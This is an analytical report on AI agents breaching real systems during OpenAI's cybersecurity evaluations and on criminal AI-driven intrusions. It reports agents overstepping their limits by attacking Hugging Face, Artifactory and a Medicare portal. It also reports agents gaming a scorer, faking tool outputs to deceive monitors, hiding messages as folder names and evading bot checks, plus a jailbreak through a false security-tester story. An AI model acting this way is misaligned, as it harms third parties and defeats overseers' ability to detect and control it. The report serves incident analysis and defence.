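This was the clearest failure of response, because the people on call understood much of what was happening and let it continue. They also missed two administrator accounts that agents had created the evening before, after exploiting a flaw to become administrators of Artifactory. On 29 June, two days after the decision to continue, agents used that access to run their own commands on the server. Responders did not find the accounts until 5 July.

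The third alert came because the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on 4 July. The next day, nearly nine days after the takeover, responders restoring it found an unauthorised account and the agents' plugins for running commands. Less disruptive agents might have kept their access for longer.

OpenAI took the server offline the day it discovered the activity, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used to become administrators and had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. The repairs fixed a flaw in the server, but the agents still had the same benchmark and access to the same kind of server. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again by a different route, and by that afternoon they had a new message board, where they wrote messages as folder names.

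OpenAI's chronology lists no alert for the next eleven days. In that time the agents broke into a program that a Modal customer was running, took data from Hugging Face and stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator credentials. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Forlini (2026) concluded in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, and for this period that is hard to dispute.

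At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected to Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a machine underneath Artifactory and created a new administrator account. One of them solved a benchmark task three minutes before the shutdown began. The tool worked, but the response was too slow to keep the agents from taking over more of the network that afternoon.

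Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points out that the secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them to interfere with the tool. An intruder trying to stay hidden would have good reason to try this, and if it succeeded, a firm that depends on one monitoring product would have few other ways to detect the intruder.

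OpenAI connected the two incidents the next day. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on the outside service, including two that Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's server during its own investigation. Neither company could identify the cause from its own evidence alone.

On 21 July, in its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That wording makes the detection sound better than it was. According to the later chronology, the alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own server, and nothing at the time pointed to Hugging Face. Shutting down the models also took longer than the statement might suggest. OpenAI reported that all workloads using that family of models had stopped by 23 July, then found another version still running and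 shut it down on 29 July.

Two documents that OpenAI published on the same day differ slightly on the early signs. The technical report says some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says "should have".

### Would the missing safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products, which it left off for the test, would have flagged the agents' behaviour. This is the company's own estimate, and it covers several safeguards.

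According to OpenAI, classifiers that screen for dangerous cybersecurity requests would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. That is probably true but not very informative, because ExploitGym tasks involve breaking into software, and a classifier that flags hacking would flag even an agent that was following its instructions. The classifiers could have prevented the intrusion by blocking the test, but they would not necessarily have shown staff which agents had gone outside it.

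OpenAI also tested its models with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in public products. In these preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by more than a factor of 100. If that reduction had applied directly to the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would have remained. This is only a rough illustration, since the agents influenced one another and a smaller group might never have started attacking. Still, when an operator launches tens of thousands of agents, even a large reduction in the rate of bad behaviour could leave some that behave badly.

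Another safeguard, called auto-review, uses a second model to check actions that need special permission before they go ahead. OpenAI ran it on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. The company does not report how many harmless actions auto-review would also have flagged.

In chain-of-thought monitoring, an AI system reads the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI used such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI says the system it has now would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

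The agents' reasoning was often very direct. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." This gives some reason to believe that a competent reader, human or AI, would have noticed the problem.

However, the comparison uses the monitoring system as it stood after the incident, when OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising the types of behaviour involved. OpenAI has not published how often the monitors would raise false alarms across all its evaluations. The estimate also assumes that someone would have acted when paged. The alert of 27 June gave OpenAI two weeks' warning, but the people who received it let the run continue.

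### What METR and Redwood Research found

Outside researchers examined part of the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests the abilities and risks of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

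The inquiry did not cover how OpenAI handled the alerts or how well its safeguards worked, and the researchers did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. They were not paid, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. They could not read all the material in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

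The only independent opinion on the safeguards is a footnote in which the outside reviewers say they think the classifiers would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. The reviewers did not test the claim about chain-of-thought monitoring, so it has no outside confirmation.

They did establish that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer. The earlier explanation was that the agents wanted the benchmark's answers, but they had learned to generate those themselves within hours of finding one another. They believed the scorer would also check how they had got the answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

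The agents therefore had a reason to hide from an automated system. At least 96 of the records contain tool outputs that agents faked, for example by running a hidden command in place of the one the record showed. The researchers found only small tests of this method and saw no agent use it to hide a larger operation, though they could not rule this out. The agent reasoning they read mentioned deceiving the scorer but never deceiving people.

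This conflicts with OpenAI's report, which says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The records OpenAI gave the researchers contained the fake outputs. OpenAI may mean a different set of logs. The disagreement matters to any firm that uses AI to review what its other AI systems have done, because the review depends on accurate records.

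The investigation also makes it less clear who stopped the attack. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. The researchers think some outside process probably ended them, but they do not know which. Activity had already fallen a long way when Hugging Face cut access on 13 July, and the drop also appears in Hugging Face's daily counts.

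OpenAI's first statement credited Hugging Face's staff and AI agents with detecting and stopping the activity. However, an unexplained shutdown on OpenAI's side had ended most of the attack more than a day before Hugging Face shut out the remaining attacking agents. Some of these noticed that their credentials had failed, and one assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Hugging Face also contacted Modal to get the attacking agents removed from the customer's program. Nobody can say how far they would have got without the shutdown on OpenAI's side.

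Some agents noticed that the attack was wrong. A few declined to take part, and others objected to particular tactics or tried to prevent the transfer of private data. In the examples OpenAI has published, they raised these objections with other agents on the message board, which no staff were reading.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new rules target both kinds of failure. For detection, the company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for every training run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It is also adding decoys that act as tripwires, a measure Lee of SANS recommended to Hugging Face's peers.

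OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and responders are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers.

The rule on pausing would have made a large difference if it had been in force in June and July. On 27 June responders knew that the alert was real, so they would have had to pause the run. On 19 July a pause would have come before 13:10 even if notification and review had each taken the full half hour, and the agents did not read the 956 secrets until 14:43. The August documents could not show whether staff will follow the rule when a pause delays an important test.

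The company has also isolated its test environments more strictly, with two separate layers of network controls, so a single compromised server should no longer provide a route to the internet. In training, it now rewards models for stopping or for reporting that a task is broken. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, which is an argument for changing both the controls and the training.

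### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on health, according to the Czech trade magazine Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. It found that it could run instructions on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia, reports that the agent read parts of the program's internal files and settings and created a small test file. The agent also reached three other government systems. OpenAI says its review found no access to patient records.

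The breach went unnoticed for about eight weeks. OpenAI found it in mid-August, when it reviewed earlier training and evaluation activity because of the Hugging Face incident. No account suggests that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed anything during that time. An agent that sends requests to a public page without logging in gives a defender little evidence of an intrusion, and it is unclear from the accounts whether the agency had AI-driven detection on the server.

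OpenAI then took almost four more weeks to tell the victim. On 1 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and did not mention the breach. On 10 September the company sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that the agency checked once a day. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary hearing that the response had not been good enough.

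The government was slow as well. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and text messages that show delays and worry in Canberra. Staff read the email on 11 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity and intelligence agency, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 96 days after the intrusion. Faster detection by OpenAI would have cut up to eight weeks from that delay, and a phone call in August would have cut most of the rest.

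OpenAI says it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. That is understandable, but a defender can use partial information. The agency could have taken the affected page offline knowing only its name.

The law did not require OpenAI to disclose the intrusion sooner. Computertrends reports that Australian rules let companies decide whether and when to disclose such incidents. The government has since accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review. These include requiring AI companies to report intrusions and misaligned behaviour immediately, and creating a regulator that can impose penalties. The government plans to introduce legislation next year. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

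The European Union already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, that duty applies once a model is on the market, and an internal prototype carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. The victim of a similar prototype could still have to wait for the operator to decide whether to tell them.

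### Other laboratories and smaller victims

Anthropic disclosed its intrusions on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission. Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and it ran on 15 systems. If the earliest breach was in April, the public learned of it up to four months later.

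Meta has also said that one of its models hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing. Axios mentions the Anthropic and Meta cases in one sentence and does not say who noticed either intrusion or whether any victim's security tools reacted.

Wijk and colleagues note reports that other companies' agents, like OpenAI's, used improvised message boards. They point to an incident report by Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. In the institute's runs, from 25 to 28 July, a human maintainer rejected the malicious code.

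In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents used four accounts on four other services, whose passwords or keys had been exposed. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI says it is notifying the services. It found no damage beyond the accounts themselves, and it does not report that any of the services had raised an alarm. Anomaly detection tends to miss logins with valid passwords.

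Automated checks hindered the agents at least once. On 10 July, before the break-in, Hugging Face rejected some of their requests as bot traffic because they came from an OpenAI server. The agents began looking for ways around the checks the same day. Wijk and colleagues do not say whether those checks used AI.

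## Criminals and spies who use capable models against companies

Since 2025, some spies and criminals have used AI to do most of the technical work of breaking into organisations. These attacks are deliberate, unlike the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents, which the companies did not intend. Three companies have published detailed accounts of such campaigns. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) covers a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group, who got into hundreds of firewalls. Clark's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) describes an extortion operation that his employer, the cloud security company Sysdig, observed.

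None of the three companies names a victim in its account, and each has a commercial interest in the subject. Anthropic sells the model that the spies used and recommends it for defence. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells security services, and Sysdig sells software that detects attacks as they happen.

| Campaign | AI's share of the work | Targets tried | Breached | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
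| GTG-1002, detected September 2025 | 80–90% of hands-on work, by Anthropic's estimate | About 30 organisations | "A handful" | False results from the AI; Anthropic's account bans |
| FortiGate firewalls, 11 January to 18 February 2026 | No figure; AI wrote tools and plans, according to AWS | Unknown; the attacker scanned the internet | More than 600 devices in over 55 countries | Patched software and closed ports |
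| JADEPUFFER, disclosed July 2026 | All the technical steps, by Sysdig's assessment; a person chose the victim | One production server, by way of another server | Both servers | Nothing that Sysdig reports |

### Spies who posed as security testers

The GTG-1002 operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own, so an agent working on one task did not see what the task was for.

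A person entered a target, and Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested a way in, and reported back. If the person approved the attack, Claude broke in, collected credentials, tried them on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People also decided whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take.

Anthropic based its estimate that Claude did 80–90% of the work on the speed, volume and pattern of requests to the model, which outsiders cannot see. Anthropic does not explain what it counted. In one of its two examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person for five to 20 minutes. Measured by time, people did roughly 3–5% of the work in these examples, compared with the 10–20% that Anthropic gives for the campaign.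 Both figures can mislead, because the people's small share included choosing every target.

The group breached a minority of its targets, one in six if "a handful" means about five. Anthropic does not say whether patched systems, the targets' security tools or its own account bans protected the others. Claude's errors also hampered the operators. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so they had to check its results. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

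Anthropic noticed the campaign because the activity went on for so long. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. It does not credit any victim, or any victim's AI-driven security tool, with noticing the campaign. Its own investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data, but Anthropic gives no comparison to show how much time this saved.

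This kind of detection works only if the attacker uses a hosted model, because nobody monitors the requests when an attacker runs an open-weight model. Other firms cannot use Anthropic's report to search for the same intruders, since it lists no network addresses or file signatures.

The attackers got past Claude's guardrails with a false story. Anthropic then strengthened its filters, and in 2026 the guardrails blocked a genuine request from Hugging Face.

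### Six hundred firewalls

A FortiGate is a firewall, which controls traffic between a company's network and the internet. Many firms also use it to let staff connect from outside. The attacker looked for FortiGates whose owners had left the management pages open to the internet, and tried common passwords on them. The owners had chosen weak passwords and had not required a second proof of identity. AWS saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the firewalls.

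The firewalls' settings contained staff passwords and a description of the network behind them. The attacker used these to move deeper into the networks and, in several organisations, copied the complete database of user credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which ransomware gangs often attack so that victims cannot restore their files. AWS does not report that any ransomware followed.

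The attacker used at least two commercial AI services throughout, both to write software and to draw up step-by-step plans with time estimates and expected success rates. In one case the attacker gave a service the full layout of a victim's network and working credentials, and asked how to reach more machines. AWS does not mention the service refusing.

AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium, although it says that so much custom software would normally suggest a well-funded team. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled whenever a real network differed from the plan. The attacker's notes record repeated failures because a service was patched, a port was closed or a flaw did not apply. In the notes on one victim, the attacker concluded that the important systems were "well-protected". The attacker usually gave up on such targets and looked for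 easier ones.

These notes are unusually good evidence for basic security measures, because the attacker had no reason to exaggerate how well the victims' defences worked. AWS chose which parts to publish, but its conclusion does little to promote its own products. Taking the management page off the internet would have blocked the entry route AWS describes, and requiring a second proof of identity would have stopped someone who had only a password.

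The total of 600 overstates the number of firms affected, since some owned several of the firewalls. It is also unclear how many suffered serious harm, because AWS does not say how often the attacker got beyond the firewall.

AWS does not credit any AI-driven security tool with stopping the campaign. It found the attacker's server during routine research, where the attacker had left plans, stolen data and source code publicly accessible, and shared its findings with partners. AWS advises firms to watch for unusual behaviour, such as odd remote logins, because legitimate security testers use many of the same tools as the attacker.

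### JADEPUFFER's human operator

JADEPUFFER got in through Langflow, open-source software for building applications on language models. A flaw in older versions lets anyone run code on the server without logging in. In May 2025, more than a year before Sysdig's disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw as one that attackers were exploiting.

The agent searched the Langflow server for credentials and then attacked a separate production server. It logged in to a database there with an administrator's password, took over a service that stores settings for other software, encrypted 1,342 items and deleted the originals. It left a ransom note in the database.

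Clark gives several reasons for thinking that a language model ran the operation. The attack code contained explanations of why each step mattered, which people rarely write in code they will use once. When a login failed, the agent sent a correct multi-step fix 31 seconds later. It also understood ordinary text on the target and sent more than 600 distinct pieces of code in a short period.

Many readers took this to mean nobody was involved. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* reported that "no human appeared to be at the controls", and HSToday's *The 'First' AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* corrected other coverage that made the same claim. According to ITPro's *'It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, Clark later clarified that a person had set up the servers behind the operation, chosen the victim and supplied credentials.

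Sysdig's original account of the JadePuffer attack describes the origin of the database password as unknown. Financial Express' *All about JadePuffer and why world’s first AI-ransomware attack needed a human* reports that people got it in an earlier, unrelated break-in and gave it to the agent. If so, the agent carried out the attack on the database server but did not have to find the way in.

Some details suggest the Langflow server was a decoy run by researchers, though Clark does not say so. He refers to "planted" text that the agent read and to files logged as captured. The operator also returned to the server after Sysdig's first report and found the same flaw still open. The database server appears to have belonged to a real victim.

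The extortion was badly done. The agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the data by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from programming documentation, and Clark cannot tell whether the model copied it from its training data or the operator controlled it. According to the agent's code, the stolen data had been backed up, but Sysdig found no evidence of this. ZeroFox (2026), another security company, said autonomous agents were likely to produce broken extortion demands like these. Such mistakes reduce the criminal's income but can make a breach more expensive for the victim.

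The operator fixed the problem with the key within weeks. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes a new ransomware program that keeps an encrypted copy of the key for the operator. The program targets about 180 file types, including trained AI models and the data used to build them. When the agent could not download the program in the usual way, it built a workaround in five minutes and 24 seconds. Common threat-intelligence tools did not recognise the program, so a defence based on lists of known malicious files would have missed it.

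Firms that use AI could also lose their models, and Sysdig estimates that rebuilding one specialised model costs between $75,000 and $500,000. A good backup kept elsewhere would avoid most of that cost.

Sysdig does not report that an AI-driven security tool, or anything else, stopped either operation. Patching Langflow, or keeping its code-running functions off the internet, would have closed the way into that server. The database should not have accepted administrator logins from the internet. A non-default key did block one attempt in the first operation. The agent tried to forge a login token with a published default key, and gave up on that approach when the server replied that it used its own. Yet Clark's conclusions list an unchanged default key among the weaknesses that the attack relied on, and he does not explain the discrepancy.

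### How much time a human team has

Security companies measure an intruder's speed by breakout time, the time between getting in and moving to another machine. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells EDR software, put the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest at 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the average was 65% faster than the year before. If that means speed rose by 65%, the earlier average was about 48 minutes, and defenders had roughly 40% less time to respond in 2025.

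CrowdStrike links the acceleration to AI, but the average breakout time covers criminal intrusions in general and does not show how much AI contributed. It also leaves out intruders who never spread, since they have no breakout time.

In a hypothetical case, an alert fires five minutes after entry, an analyst opens it ten minutes later and then spends ten minutes checking it. That leaves four minutes before the average intruder moves to another machine. The analyst has enough time to approve one prepared action, such as isolating a machine or locking an account, but not to trace the whole intrusion or negotiate a shutdown with the owner of an important system. Only an automatic block or a barrier already in place would help in the 27-second case.

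OpenAI's deadlines for alerts about its own agents are long enough that an average criminal would spread to other systems before anyone had to pause anything.

An attack continues after breakout. In Anthropic's example of data theft, Claude needed two to six hours to search a database and sort what it found, so a team that misses the first half hour may still prevent most of the harm. Roey Eliyahu, the head of Salt Security, told ITPro that the time between the first signal and serious damage is now "measured in seconds, not hours". He was responding to the 31-second fix in the JADEPUFFER case, which shows how fast an agent can recover from one failed step. Some attacks will be that fast, judging by Salivio's account of an intruder who began copying data within four minutes, but JADEPUFFER does not establish a general rule.

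Slow approval can waste the time that AI saves. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an AI-assisted investigation that recommends a response in minutes, after which the customer's rules require a change request, a maintenance window and a wait of up to 48 hours. Forty-eight hours is about 100 times CrowdStrike's average breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to others. A faster tool would make almost no difference to such a firm unless the firm approved some actions in advance.

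Companies also have less time to patch. Sophos reports that a US government directive of June 2026 cut the deadline for fixing the most dangerous flaws to three days, partly because of AI. Attackers exploited one flaw within 24 hours of someone publishing a working example, and another within 36 hours. Sysdig argues that watching for malicious behaviour now matters more than patching before attackers can exploit a flaw (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Fast exploitation doesn't explain the JADEPUFFER or FortiGate attacks, though, because the Langflow flaw in the JADEPUFFER case had been public for over a year and the FortiGate attacker got into the firewalls with passwords.

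### New attacks or faster old ones

The alarmed view is that attackers who use AI no longer need skill. Anthropic called its case a "fundamental shift" and said that less experienced groups could now potentially attack on the same scale. Clark argued that anyone who can pay to run an agent can now run ransomware, and that someone using stolen access to a model pays almost nothing. Ensar Seker, security chief of SOCRadar, told SiliconANGLE that this "dramatically lowers the operational cost of ransomware campaigns".

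Sophos takes a more restrained view, based on its casework and data from more than 625,000 customers. It finds that AI speeds up familiar operations and that evidence of entirely new attack types is "limited rather than absent". It regards GTG-1002 as an anomaly and says that nobody has confirmed fully autonomous campaigns at scale. On criminal forums, its researchers found some users buying access to AI models and trying to hire a specialist in writing prompts, while others dismissed AI altogether. ZeroFox had not seen ready-made kits for agent-run attacks on sale.

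The alarmed and restrained readings agree that the attackers' techniques were largely familiar. GTG-1002 relied mostly on standard open-source tools, the FortiGate attacker used methods that AWS calls well known, and Clark wrote that no individual technique in JADEPUFFER was new. The readings differ over how much it matters that attackers can now repeat these techniques quickly and cheaply. It probably matters most to firms with an exposed login page or an unpatched server, which attackers may not have had time to find before. The FortiGate notes suggest that the probability of a breach rises less for firms without such weaknesses.

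CrowdStrike's count of AI-enabled attacks rose by 89%, but the true number is probably higher than any company can prove because, as Sophos notes, AI use often leaves no trace in telemetry. Surveys that ask firms what share of their breaches were AI-enabled have the same problem. Investigators learned of the FortiGate attacker's methods from an open server and of JADEPUFFER's from explanations in its code. Published cases therefore overrepresent careless attackers and may omit groups that hide their AI use well.

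Companies can also mistakenly identify AI attacks. The security firm ESET announced PromptLock in August 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware, but it was most likely an academic demonstration.

More cases have followed GTG-1002. The malware catalogue Malpedia links 37 group labels to a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. The list shows that misuse extends beyond a few groups, but not how much of the work AI did for each.

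Malware that queries a language model while it runs comes closest to a new technique. LameHug prompted a hosted model to write commands suited to each machine it infected, which makes the malware harder to recognise by examining its code in advance. Ukraine's computer emergency team attributes LameHug, with moderate confidence, to the Russian group APT28. Sophos says that defenders can still look for the program's traffic to AI services. That traffic is harder to pick out in a firm whose own staff and software use those services all day.

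In May 2026, Sophos found an attacker running about a dozen AI agents on an unauthorised device in a customer's network. The agents wrote malware and tested it against EDR software from Sophos and CrowdStrike. They built nearly 80 modules and tried more than 70 evasion methods, doing weeks of work in days. In their notes, the agents claimed almost complete success. Sophos says the evidence does not fully support this, though it has an interest in protecting its product's reputation. The attacker later used the results to deploy ransomware and steal data.

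Attackers have long tested malware against security products before using it. With agents, they can repeat these tests many more times, so buyers can rely less on a product's record against last year's attacks to predict how it will do against the next one.

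## Models against test networks

Real intrusions are a poor guide to how often AI agents succeed, because investigators rarely learn about the attempts that failed. Researchers can count the failures on a cyber range, which AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, describes as a controlled, simulated network that mimics real systems. They give an AI agent a fixed starting point and a goal, then let it work alone over many steps. They test every model on the same machines and can repeat the attempt as often as their budget allows. They can also add or remove a defence and see what changes, which nobody can do in a real attack.

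### The Last Ones

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent starts with access to the network and must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an attack of 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, including reconnaissance, credential theft, lateral movement and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack.

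AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives results from ten attempts per leading model, each limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three times, the first model to do so. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The later Mythos Preview also solved Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had never solved it.

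Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable and each finished about half the time, a gap of three or more would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower results make it more likely that the improvement is real.

GPT-5.6 Sol has since achieved the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, and both nearly complete the range on average, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Open-weight models are some way behind. GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to analyse its own intrusion, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model less than seven months older. A full 100-million-token run costs only about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

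AISI states that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tooling, and that models faced no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. It listed active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response as features for future ranges. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had gained access to the network, but said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

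The finish rate of six in ten therefore applies to a firm where nobody is monitoring the network. An agent on this range could probe every machine and fail repeatedly without consequence. Similar activity inside Hugging Face triggered warnings, although the company was slow to act on them.

### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes its next major test, a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to the goal. AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, as the Spanish-language site Diario TI reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

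GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come close to mastering The Last Ones, never solved it. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the simulated company had separate corporate, management and research networks, a dedicated machine for administrators, and automated endpoint protection. It had no security operations center (SOC), and neither people nor AI responded to incidents. Zero Energy therefore tests whether a model can get past preventive controls and automatic blocks, but not whether it can succeed when defenders respond to alarms.

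A misconfigured router also helped the models by letting them reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login credentials. AISI called this position "assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The result therefore gives little evidence about whether the models could get in from outside, though real companies misconfigure routers too.

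Other conditions made the network easier to attack than a carefully run one. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it did not work well in the simulation. The network's security updates dated from before September, so they were at least ten weeks old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. But the network had no real users to trick and none of the neglected old systems that build up in most companies. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

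Haigh warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own.

AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what a customer could do with the public versions. Firms should not rely on this difference for long, because Haigh expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027, and their users can remove any safeguards.

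According to Diario TI, Haigh thinks such attacks would be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A staffed team could isolate machines well within that time, but a firm that needs 48 hours to approve a change could not. An agent trying to hide might work more slowly, but the models had no reason to avoid notice in Zero Energy.

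A separate evaluation by Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, suggests that models are improving more slowly at evading detection than at attacking. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of short network-attack challenges, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion challenges, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with the Zero Energy results, but Irregular and AISI may mean different things by "hardened", and AISI's models started inside the network.

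### AI attackers against AI defenders

Few experiments have tested AI attackers against defenders who respond. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations need such defenders, partly because models may soon solve test networks without them too easily for the results to be informative. The two most relevant studies, both from 2026, come from overlapping teams at Alias Robotics, which develops the agents it tested, and CYBER RANGES, which supplies simulated networks for security exercises. Both companies would benefit if AI defenders proved useful.

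In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on the same networks with and without an AI defender. The defender tightened security settings, watched for intruders and responded while the attacker worked. On some networks, the team measured the attacker's success by the number of flags it found (hidden markers that prove it reached a machine), and on others by the number of machines it fully controlled.

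| Network | Defending model | Attacker's result without a defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source range, 6 machines | Claude Opus 4.6 | All flags | No flags |
| Open-source range, 30 machines | Claude Opus 4.6 | All flags | No flags |
| Military intelligence range | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 machines | None |
| Enterprise range | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 of 13 machines | About 6 |
| Enterprise range | alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics | 11 of 13 machines | 11 of 13 |

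The figures for the open-source range come from the most effective defensive setup the team tried. The figure of about six follows from the reported 45% drop.

The last row shows why time to detection is a risky measure of a tool's value. On the enterprise range, alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 and removed malware that the larger model had left in place. But it did not replace the network's credentials, it locked itself out, and the attacker took as many machines as it did with no defender.

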